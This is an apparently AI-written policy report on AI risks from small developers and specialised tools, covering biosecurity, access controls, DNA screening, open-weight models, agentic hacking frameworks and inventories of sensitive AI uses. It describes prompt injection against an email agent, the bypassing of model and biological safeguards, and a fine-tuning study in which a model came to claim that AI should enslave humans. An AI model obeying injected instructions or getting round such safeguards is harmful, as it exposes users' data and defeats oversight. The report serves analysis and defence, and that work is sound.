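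Lee and colleagues concluded that agents could lower the expertise needed for the early stages of using biological tools. They ran their tests entirely on computers and did not measure whether a novice with an agent could make anything in a laboratory.

### Reasons for doubt

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence in December 2024 and concluded that it did not support popular fears about AI and biology. Many studies were speculative, had weak methods or disclosed too little about them. One influential exercise found that chatbots could help students plan an attack, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND researchers included such a group in a study of 45 people and found that access to a language model made no significant difference to the quality of the plans. OpenAI also found no significant difference in a study of 100 people.

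They also doubted that biological tools were reliable enough to be very dangerous. A model that has learned patterns in protein data may know almost nothing about the underlying physics and chemistry. Drug researchers had struggled to turn AlphaFold's predictions into practical results, and attackers would have the same trouble. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) was similarly cautious, finding "a distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks of such tools.

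A trial in early 2026 supported the view that laboratory work is a serious obstacle. Active Site, a non-profit, had 153 novices attempt biology tasks with either a language model from mid-2025 or the internet without AI. Transformer reported that only 5 to 7 per cent of each group completed the three core tasks, and that the model did not significantly help. Participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource. If the groups were about equal in size, only four or five people in each succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also did not test biological tools or the much stronger models released since.

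Lack of motive may be a bigger obstacle to biological attacks than lack of skill. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet such attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer there had been fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether lack of knowledge has stopped people or hardly anyone wants to try.

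People who worry more about these tools reply that the obstacles are shrinking. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues that AI is fundamentally changing the biological threat by shortening work that once required years of expertise and expensive laboratories. The point about expertise has some support. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems, according to Transformer. Solving a problem on paper is easier than doing the experiment, but the result weakens the claim that only years of laboratory work can teach this kind of knowledge.

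A second reply is that the lack of published evidence is only modestly reassuring, because the evidence would probably stay thin whether or not the danger was real. Researchers can test a chatbot fairly safely by asking it for information that experts already have. But testing whether a biological tool can design a deadlier virus could mean creating one, which Halstead argues would be too dangerous and too costly. Researchers may also keep worrying results private.

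Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on preventing AI-enabled attacks, told Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Guerra was more concerned about open tools and data from universities and research institutes than about those that drug companies already keep private.

Peppin and colleagues, who are among the sceptics, recommend focusing on models built or adapted for biology, and studying how they affect every step towards an attack, instead of treating all general-purpose models as biological risks. The sceptics do not conclude that small laboratories deserve less attention than frontier companies.

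### Controlling access

Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. For this reason, Carter and Butchello propose that developers base access to a model on its risk. Writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, they distinguish between downloading a whole model and sending requests to it on a server that the developer controls.

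| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the developer's server |
|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4: high | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

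A developer might confirm an institutional email address for the lower levels of checking. For the highest, it might verify the person's identity, look at publications and funding documents, and contact a colleague who knows about the project. A server also lets the developer watch for unusual requests and block some.

Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3. Anyone can use a version on the company's server, while academics and other non-commercial users can download the model. A university group would find this harder because it would have to pay for the server and keep checking users after the student who built the tool had left. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap hosting and shared platforms that could check users on behalf of many laboratories.

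The checks could also exclude legitimate scientists. Someone at a new institute in a poor country may have few publications and no familiar employer to vouch for them. Carter and Butchello therefore recommend flexible criteria and clear rules. They add that a server can widen access, because users no longer need their own powerful computers or much technical skill. This helps underfunded vaccine researchers, but it also removes an obstacle that has kept novices away, so the monitoring has to be good enough to compensate.

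Developers would usually have to judge the risk of their own tools, often without expertise in weapons. Carter and Butchello suggest some warning signs, such as a model that works across many organisms or was trained on new laboratory data that nobody else has. They admit that no established method exists for assigning the levels.

Access rules can also fail. The Congressional Research Service reports that in September 2026, Anthropic described working scientists getting round its biological safeguards, including measures meant to keep out users in certain regions. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm. Controls inside the biological tools may be even less dependable. In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that such controls did not stop current AI agents.

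### Leaving out dangerous data

Developers can also filter training data so that a model doesn't learn dangerous things. According to Epoch AI, about a third of the biology-specific models with safeguards, or roughly six models, were trained on data that left out some sequences from viruses and other organisms that cause disease.

Filtering can protect a model even after people have downloaded it. A small laboratory can filter the data once and does not need to check every user. But someone with the missing data and enough skill could train the model further and restore at least part of what it lacked. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents may make this easier. Filtering is therefore much more useful when the dangerous data are hard to obtain than when they are already public.

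Leaving this data out may also deprive vaccine researchers of information they need. David Manheim, the founder of a non-profit research organisation, told Transformer that general-purpose language models should probably be trained without data on the microbiology of infectious diseases, even though this would make them less useful for some research. For specialised tools, Guerra suggests giving verified scientists access to the most sensitive data and leaving the rest open.

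### Screening DNA orders

Someone who has designed a gene on a computer will often order the DNA from a company, which can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks happen when a digital design becomes physical material. They do not depend on whether the design came from a student's model, a frontier model or no AI at all, so they do not require finding and supervising hundreds of small developers.

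For years, American companies screened orders for synthetic DNA voluntarily. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires anyone with federal funding for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check both customers and orders, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology must write the standards and tests for suppliers. These duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not on developers of biological AI tools.

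The new US rules on synthetic DNA will take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting in the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change real progress but said it was unclear whether the institute would get enough money to do the work in time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the rules would make misuse harder, and hoped they would lead companies to screen all their customers.

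The rule currently doesn't cover buyers without federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close this gap. Many companies that a wider law would affect already support one. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter from June signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and by leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

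Screening in one country does not stop someone from ordering in another. However, the size of the American market may help. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt screening to sell to American customers, without waiting for a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives.

Screening will also have to keep improving as biological tools do. Checking against a list of known threats may miss a new design that works in a similar way. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that efforts to expand these lists could quickly fall behind, although it considers current AI far from making new organisms easy to design. The Frontier Model Forum cites recent tests in which updated software detected some sequences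 that AI had altered.

Sentinel Bio, the foundation that paid for Epoch AI's survey, has set two targets for 2030: more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if suppliers meet both targets, some dangerous orders could still get through.

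Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that screening was necessary but only one of many defences, partly because scientists can alter organisms without ordering new DNA. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help whether a pandemic began with an attack or in nature.

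## Does the risk come from the application or from the model beneath it?

Many specialised products are general-purpose models with another company's software built around them. When such a product causes harm, the fault may lie in the model, in something the application developer added, or in a combination that neither company tested. Products that share a model can also fail together. Capable models are now free to download, so a small developer can build on abilities that only frontier companies had a few months earlier.

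### What an application developer inherits and adds

Suppose a start-up builds an assistant for hospital nurses on a large provider's model. The assistant inherits the model's ability to summarise notes and explain drugs, along with abilities that no nurse needs, such as writing malicious code. It also inherits the model's errors. If the model tends to invent a plausible dose when it lacks the right one, the assistant will do the same unless the start-up finds a way to catch the error.

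An application also inherits the underlying model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which varies widely between models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It refused none of SaferAI's tasks on cyberattacks and on biology that could be misused. A developer who builds on such a model has to supply the missing safeguards. Too many refusals can also be a problem, since a nurse may urgently need to know what dose of a painkiller is fatal.

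Everything the start-up adds makes the assistant more useful and creates a new way for it to fail.

| What the start-up adds | Why it is useful | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Keep answers short and about nursing | They say nothing about children's doses |
| Data | Answers follow the hospital's own drug guide | The guide is out of date |
| Tools | The assistant can look up a patient's record | It opens the record of someone with the same name |
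| Permissions | It can change a prescription | A mistake takes effect before anyone checks it |
| Users | Patients at home can use it as well | They cannot recognise a bad answer as a nurse could |

Tools and permissions matter most when the product is an agent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* gives the example of an assistant that manages someone's email. An attacker sends a message containing hidden instructions to collect sensitive emails and forward them. The model may follow them, because it does not reliably distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads. This attack is called prompt injection, and no developer has a complete defence against it.

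The weakness is in the model, but the damage depends on what the developer connected to it. The attack on the email assistant needs private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these stops the theft. For example, the developer could let the assistant write only to approved addresses. Ordinary software can enforce that limit however badly the model behaves, much as a mechanical cut-off limits a chlorine pump. However, the assistant would then be unable to reply to anyone new.

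Users make some of these choices. The campaign group Privacy International explains in *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* that people first connect a chatbot to a service such as their email, then decide which actions to permit. Many will tick a box that always allows access, because repeated requests are tiresome. Researchers have already manipulated chatbots through a shared file and a calendar invitation. Anthropic and OpenAI advise users to monitor what their agents do, which Privacy International considers an unreasonable burden. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build the models, calls security a shared responsibility, but also warns that people may click through approval requests without reading them.

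### The teddy bear that discussed sex

Kumma, a talking teddy bear, shows how an application and the model beneath it can combine to create risk. The Singapore company FoloToy sold the bear for $99. It sent what a child said over the internet to a general-purpose model, by default OpenAI's GPT-4o, and spoke the reply aloud. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG reported that in its tests the bear had told researchers where to find knives and matches, and had discussed sexual fetishes in detail after they raised the subject.

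The knowledge came from the model, which had learned from text written largely by and for adults. Part of the failure to withhold it probably came from the model too. That August, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and PIRG found that the toys it tested behaved worse the longer a session lasted.

FoloToy wrote the instructions that made the model act as a friendly bear. It was also responsible for checking the replies before a child heard them, and any checks it had were inadequate. It sold the bear for young children, although OpenAI said ChatGPT was not meant for children under 13. An explanation of fetishes that would be unremarkable from a chatbot answering an adult's question is alarming from a child's soft toy.

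The testers were adults who deliberately tested the toy's limits, and PIRG did not report that the toy had injured a child. But neither a test of GPT-4o with adult users nor a short demonstration of the toy would have revealed the problem.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models. FoloToy withdrew the bear, then put it back on sale later that month after what it described as a week of safety review. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can cut off a careless customer. If FoloToy had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own server, no model provider could have cut off its access.

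### How fine-tuning can weaken safeguards

A developer can also damage a model's safeguards while trying to improve the model. Most models learn to refuse dangerous requests late in training, from examples of good and bad answers. Fine-tuning changes some of the parameters that were adjusted at that stage. If the nursing start-up trains its model on 5,000 questions that all receive a helpful answer, helpful answers become more likely. None of those examples rewards a refusal, so the model can become less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

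The start-up might easily miss this. In a hypothetical example, fine-tuning raises a model's score on nursing questions from 80 to 90 per cent, but also raises the number of dangerous requests it wrongly answers from 2 in every 100 to 20. A developer who tests only the nursing questions will see an improvement and release a model that is ten times as likely to answer a dangerous request.

*Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes research in which users weakened a model's safeguards by accident. Small changes that looked harmless could make the model misbehave, and standard tests often failed to detect the problem.

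Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user about them. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of the resulting model's answers were harmful, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training examples made clear that the user wanted the flawed code for a security class. Every example in the main experiment contained flawed code, which is unlikely in a normal company's data, so the result is better evidence that the effect exists than that it is common.

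Developers can reduce the danger by including some refusals among the new examples and by repeating the original model's safety tests afterwards. A small company may not have those tests, because model developers do not always publish them. It may also assume that the original developer's safety results still apply, although they might not for a fine-tuned model.

### Fifty utilities and one supplier

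A model or product that many organisations use creates a risk that none of them can see by examining its own system. For example, suppose two regions each have fifty water utilities, and each utility's control software has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day. In the first region, every utility uses different software and the failures are independent. In the second, all fifty use software from one supplier, and a fault in it stops them all on the same day. Both regions average 0.5 failures a day (50 × 0.01), but the first region's failures are spread over many days, while in the second all fifty utilities fail together on about one day in a hundred.

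| On any given day | Fifty independent systems | Fifty systems that share one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 39.5% | 1% |
| Chance that five or more fail | about 0.015% | 1% |
| Chance that all fifty fail | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 1% |

The first region has a failure most weeks, but nearly always has dozens of working utilities that can lend engineers or send water in tankers. The second has no failures on 99 days in every 100, but on the remaining day all its utilities fail at once and no neighbour can help. An inspector who looked only at each utility's average failure rate would consider the two regions equally safe.

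Real systems usually fall between these extremes. Reliability engineers often estimate what fraction of failures has a shared cause. If that fraction is only a tenth, each utility has a 0.9 per cent chance per day of failing by itself and a 0.1 per cent chance of failing with all the others. The region would still lose all fifty about once every 1,000 days.

The shared part does not have to be a frontier model. A small supplier of dosing software could cause the same failure if it had fifty customers. But general-purpose models can hide the connection. The utilities might deliberately buy from ten suppliers, unaware that all ten built on the same model. A bad update from the provider could then affect every product, although some might have safeguards that catch the fault. Sharing also has an advantage, because the provider can repair the fault once for everyone. But with an open-weight model,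 each supplier has its own copy and must install the repair itself.

### What small models can do

Some application developers need neither a large provider nor a large model. In January, *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined what people could do with language models of fewer than 30 billion parameters and with lightweight image and audio models. Puri, a researcher at RAND, collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six tests of skills such as mathematics and reasoning, and found that the model size needed for an average score of 35 per cent had fallen about tenfold in a year.

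The tenfold fall is for a middling score, as the best model on the list reached 52 per cent. It shows that moderate ability became much cheaper, not that a laptop can run a model with frontier ability. The data seem to end in early 2025, so they miss much of the progress since then. Puri cautions that developers may have tuned some models to do well on such tests without making them more useful.

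The study then estimated the computing power needed for fraud, disinformation, fake sexual images used for blackmail, and other campaigns. Puri started from real cases, such as a network of automated accounts that posted about Brexit and an email scam that took millions of dollars from a company. Puri broke each case into the text, images and audio an attacker would have to generate, then measured the computation for each piece on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. Repeated simulations varied details such as the length of a fake voicemail and the resolution of an image.

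Most of the simulated campaigns needed no more than a single V100 GPU or an Apple M2 Ultra, a chip sold in desktop computers. Ten V100s, which would cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the highest estimates.

These simulations measured whether an attacker could produce the material, not whether anyone would believe it. Puri admits that it is "not totally proven" that models of this size are good enough for the campaigns to succeed, but cites some supporting evidence. In experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group, and people recognised fake faces and voices only about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. A real campaign would also need convincing accounts, phone numbers and a way to collect the money, which the compute estimate leaves out.

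Lowering the compute threshold would not solve the problem, because any limit low enough to stop fraudsters would also block legitimate work. Puri found that ordinary tasks, such as predicting protein structures or training a spam filter, required more computation than any of the simulated campaigns. One typical biomedical experiment used enough computation to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content.

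### Apps that make fake nude images

Apps that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude are the clearest case of small specialised tools causing harm, and the harm has been observed rather than forecast or simulated. The best-known early example, DeepNude, appeared in 2019. According to Puri, it used a version of pix2pix, an image model light enough to run on ordinary hardware. Its anonymous creator had trained it on more than 10,000 photographs of naked women, and it worked only on images of women.

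The creator withdrew DeepNude within days of the first press report, but copies had already spread. The security company Sensity reported that by July 2020, users of a similar tool on Telegram had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women, some apparently under 18. In 2023, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that fake nudes of them were circulating, and the suspects were boys from local schools. Criminals also use such images for blackmail.

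In these cases the harm came almost entirely from the application. DeepNude had only one function, which was abusive, and no safeguard in a frontier model would have made any difference. It is the kind of narrow, harmful model that Anderljung and colleagues would leave to targeted law.

Large companies can cause the same harm much faster, however. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the general-purpose chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Small developers had made this abuse possible years earlier, but xAI made it available to hundreds of millions of people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

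### How far open-weight models lag behind

Small developers who want more ability than a light model offers can download a much larger one. How soon they can match frontier models varies by ability.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured general ability with an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The frontier score was 368.

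The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's comparison for GLM-5.3, then the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking tests.

| Estimate | Ability | Best open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
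| Raschka, December 2026 | General, American models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after the October estimate. Its results on the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges suggest a lag of about five months in hacking, although that is only one comparison.

The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones whose questions developers have not seen, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by nearly a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from hosting rather than the models themselves, because some outside companies run open models badly. Raschka also points out that frontier companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Someone worried about frontier companies' internal models should therefore assume a longer lag than these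 figures show.

A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so storing them at one byte each takes 1.1 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a good gaming computer's graphics card holds. A small company can rent suitable servers, but a teenager with a laptop probably won't. Smaller models take longer to match frontier performance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models able to run on consumer hardware did so within a year.

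### Attackers as application developers

Criminals already build products on open models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers use agentic offensive frameworks, which let a model run a series of hacking tools and decide what to try next. Security teams originally developed them to test their own defences. The NCSC attributes the fall in attackers' costs largely to the wide availability of these frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones.

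Artex was the framework getting the most attention in November. It was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Artex is a specialised application in the same sense as the nursing assistant. The model provides the ability to plan and write code, and the framework adds tools, instructions and persistence. Removing either would make the attack slower or more expensive.

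The NCSC says the attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten password key, and that their tools offer nothing a typical attacker could not already get. But attacks are now faster and cheaper because an agent can search an organisation's systems exhaustively. They are also noisy, so for now they are easy to detect. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency has seen, but that is much less reassuring for a rural utility that has never had a security team than for a large bank.

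Open-weight models can do more than repeat old attacks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, but SaferAI's results for the previous version are broadly consistent with these findings. Fasano and colleagues add that defenders can use the model too.

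### Does frontier ability become small-developer ability?

Small developers can get the abilities of frontier language models after some months, but by then the leading companies have moved on. Small developers also can't run the models at the same scale. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can run a few agents on a rented server, while a frontier company can run thousands.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with Western cyber agencies that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. But delaying their access can still be valuable. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend important software, and Fasano and colleagues credit the programme with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable models were freely available. GLM-5.3 users cannot exploit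 the vulnerabilities that companies fixed in time.

Tests of frontier models also give early warning to people who worry mainly about small developers. The tests indicate what a waterworks will soon have to withstand, even if it never buys a frontier product.

Not every risk spreads from the frontier in this way. A better language model does not make a chlorine doser with a faulty sensor more dangerous, and the biological tools that worry experts depend more on data than on compute. The spread of frontier ability mainly affects misuse and products built on general-purpose models. Such products may soon be much more common. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive work, and that this will attract investment in efficient models for particular fields. More small developers would then be responsible for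 safeguards that a large provider now maintains.

The Centre for Future Generations would let companies release advanced models openly only after showing that the risks are manageable. It acknowledges that one company can release a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. Unless almost every capable developer accepts the same limits, the rule can at most delay the release of dangerous models.

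Organisations may also need to act faster in that time than they are used to. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Firefox's developers publish their code, so a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. The attacks worked on six releases and cost about $1,000 each. A small utility that installs updates every three months would leave such a flaw open for most of those three months.

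## How can sensitive uses be found?

A sensitive use of AI is one in which an error or abuse could cause serious harm, such as setting the chlorine dose at a waterworks or deciding who has committed benefit fraud. Nobody has a complete list of such uses, so a government that learned of a fault in dosing software would have to find out which waterworks used it before it could warn them all.

### Why they are hard to see

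A few large companies train frontier models, and they usually announce each new one. Specialised systems come from thousands of suppliers, universities and in-house teams, which may tell only their customers. Contracts between hospitals and software firms are usually private, and most private organisations have no general duty to report the AI they use.

Buyers may not know that a product they use contains AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in 2024 that infrastructure operators have long bought commercial security software that contains AI. Suppliers now build models into industrial controllers too. The US International Trade Commission (USITC), a federal agency, had to check its own offices for AI. USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists only uses that come with commercial products such as Microsoft's Copilot and Teams. A private utility that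 doesn't have to file an inventory might not check its products for AI.

There are several ways to search, and each misses something different.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers and inventories | Declarations by developers and public bodies | Named systems and their purposes | Most private users and exempt bodies |
| Surveys of operators | Answers from staff | The share of organisations that use AI | AI that staff do not know about |
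| Incident databases | News stories and official reports | Known failures | Systems that have not failed, and unreported failures |
| Usage data from model providers | Records of customers' requests | The kinds of task people use a model for | Narrow models and downloaded models |
| Supplier mapping | Contracts and product documents | Products and models that many users share | Confidential deals |
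| Automated scanning | Scientific papers and public software | Large catalogues of tools | Private software and how people use the tools |

### Registers and inventories

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to register high-risk systems in certain areas in a database before selling them. According to the European Commission's *Article 49*, public authorities must also register their use of these systems. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that private deployers have no such duty. The database can therefore show that a product exists without showing which companies use it.

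Infrastructure uses are harder to search for because AI safety components in water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic and digital infrastructure are listed in national registers instead of the EU database. Someone looking for every registered AI system for dosing chlorine in the EU would have to search the registers of up to 27 countries.

A developer can also decide that its system is not high-risk even though it belongs to a listed area. The Commission proposed exempting these developers from registration, but lawmakers kept the requirement, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), reduces the information they must give. Inspectors can use these entries to look for systems that developers have wrongly judged not to be high-risk. However, the EU has postponed many of its high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028,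 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so the database may have few entries until then.

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in the government's inventory for 2025, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The rest included planned and retired systems.

The inventory is a poor measure of how fast AI is spreading. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 56 agencies and a 105 per cent rise in use cases in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 agencies and a 69 per cent rise. Both give the same 2025 total, so the growth rates must differ because of the 2024 totals, which were 1,757 and roughly 2,130 respectively. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but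 a spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency had mainly changed what it reported.

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to contribute. The Justice Department says its inventory is incomplete because it withheld some information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The 11 small agencies that took part submitted only 60 uses between them.

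Agencies labelled 445 uses "high-impact". A search for that label would miss another 110 that agencies first presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings also found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information, such as details of testing, monitoring and appeals. An investigator can therefore use the inventory to find sensitive uses, but often can't tell from it whether anyone has made them safe.

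Britain's register is much smaller, with 125 records when officials described it in *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Departments met a target to publish records of all the tools they had identified by the end of 2025, but the target left out their associated public bodies. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* requires central departments to take part and only encourages the wider public sector to do so.

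### Surveys and incident databases

Surveys can reach private companies that no register covers. S&P Global (2026) used a survey of staff at utilities and oil and gas companies and found that AI had spread widely but not always according to a plan. When AI spreads without a plan, even a company's managers may not have a full list of its uses.

Many surveys of infrastructure come from companies that sell to it. In one for the security firm Bridewell, reported by Computer Weekly, 36 per cent of 600 cybersecurity professionals said their organisations used AI to automate incident response. Security staff are a good source on security software but may know little about a model that adjusts a boiler. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) describes AI in utilities as having reached "active deployment", which could cover anything from maintenance forecasts to direct control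 of a pump. Surveys would be better at finding sensitive uses if they asked which physical settings software can change without a person's approval.

Surveys also usually promise anonymity, so they can show that a problem is common but not where it is. The smallest operators are probably the least likely to answer, since a water authority with only one employee, for example, has little time for questionnaires.

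Incident databases record harm that has already happened, and one failure can lead investigators to similar systems elsewhere. After the false fraud accusations in Michigan, for example, officials could have asked which other states had given software the same power.

But such databases leave out systems that have not yet failed, so a rare catastrophe would be recorded only when it was too late to prevent it. They also miss failures that no journalist noticed or that a utility recorded only as a sensor fault. Official records are more complete where the law requires reports, as with self-driving car crashes in the United States.

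### Usage data and supplier mapping

Companies that run general-purpose models on their own servers have records of what customers ask for. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) compares several published studies of such data. In November 2025, computing and mathematical work made up about 52 per cent of the use of Anthropic's Claude through its developer interface, although fewer than 2 per cent of the world's workers have such jobs. Providers can also link accounts to types of customer, so a provider could in principle count how many water companies use its model.

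A provider would still not know what happens to the answers. A request to calculate a chlorine dose could come from a student, or from software that sends the result straight to a pump. Stein thinks providers probably do not monitor the highest-stakes uses of agents. Providers also have no records from someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, or from a supplier who trains a narrow model from scratch.

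Supplier mapping instead starts with a product and identifies its customers. It could be efficient, because one supplier may serve hundreds of small operators that would never appear in a survey. Contractors helped to build 72 per cent of the US government's fully operational uses for which agencies reported who built them. Government Executive found that 102 uses in the inventory relied on a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 on Claude.

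A supplier map can also reveal where one fault could cause many failures, such as when fifty utilities unknowingly depend on the same model. Some financial regulators already track how heavily important firms depend on a few language models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* says that the American AI sector as a whole has no formal map of its assets. The group wants the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure, partly to fill this gap.

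Information about sensitive uses is hard to get because suppliers treat customer lists as trade secrets and may not know which models their own suppliers use. Government agencies can need it quickly. By April 2026, for example, the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, and an agency could fully comply only if it knew which of its purchased products contained Claude.

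### A scan of 177,436 agent tools

The largest automated search so far was for tools that let AI agents read or change things outside the model. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as one for reading a calendar and another for adding appointments.

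Stein searched GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. The search found 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and servers that nobody had marked as a favourite, then used a language model to discard entries that were not real servers. That left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

The language model then sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for instance by editing a file, sending money or steering a drone. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 items without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with them about 81 per cent of the time.

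Stein estimated how much harm a tool could do by matching it to a task in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The model chose one of 12 broad fields, then one of 400 narrower groups, then a single task from nearly 18,800. The database includes a survey in which workers report how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Stein linked the tasks to occupations and treated a survey score above 75 out of 100 as high-stakes.

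This rating describes the occupation, not the tool. Many medical tools support high-stakes occupations but only process images and do not authorise prescriptions. Conversely, a tool for managing computer systems would get a medium rating even if an agent could use it to shut down a hospital's network.

For popularity, Stein used monthly downloads from two public software libraries.

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
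|---|---|---|
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% | 65% |
| Action tools' share, registered companies' tools only | 21% | 71% |
| Share of downloads for general-purpose tools, such as web browsers | 41% | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 | 1,578 |

The payment figures start in January 2025 and the others in November 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a blog post about the study, gives slightly different numbers, with action tools starting at a 24 per cent share and payment servers growing from 46 to over 1,200 in the year to January 2026. The blog post seems to use an earlier version of the data. The paper's 27 per cent is the better starting share, because its payment count runs a month later and Stein's abstract on the institute's website also gives 27 per cent.

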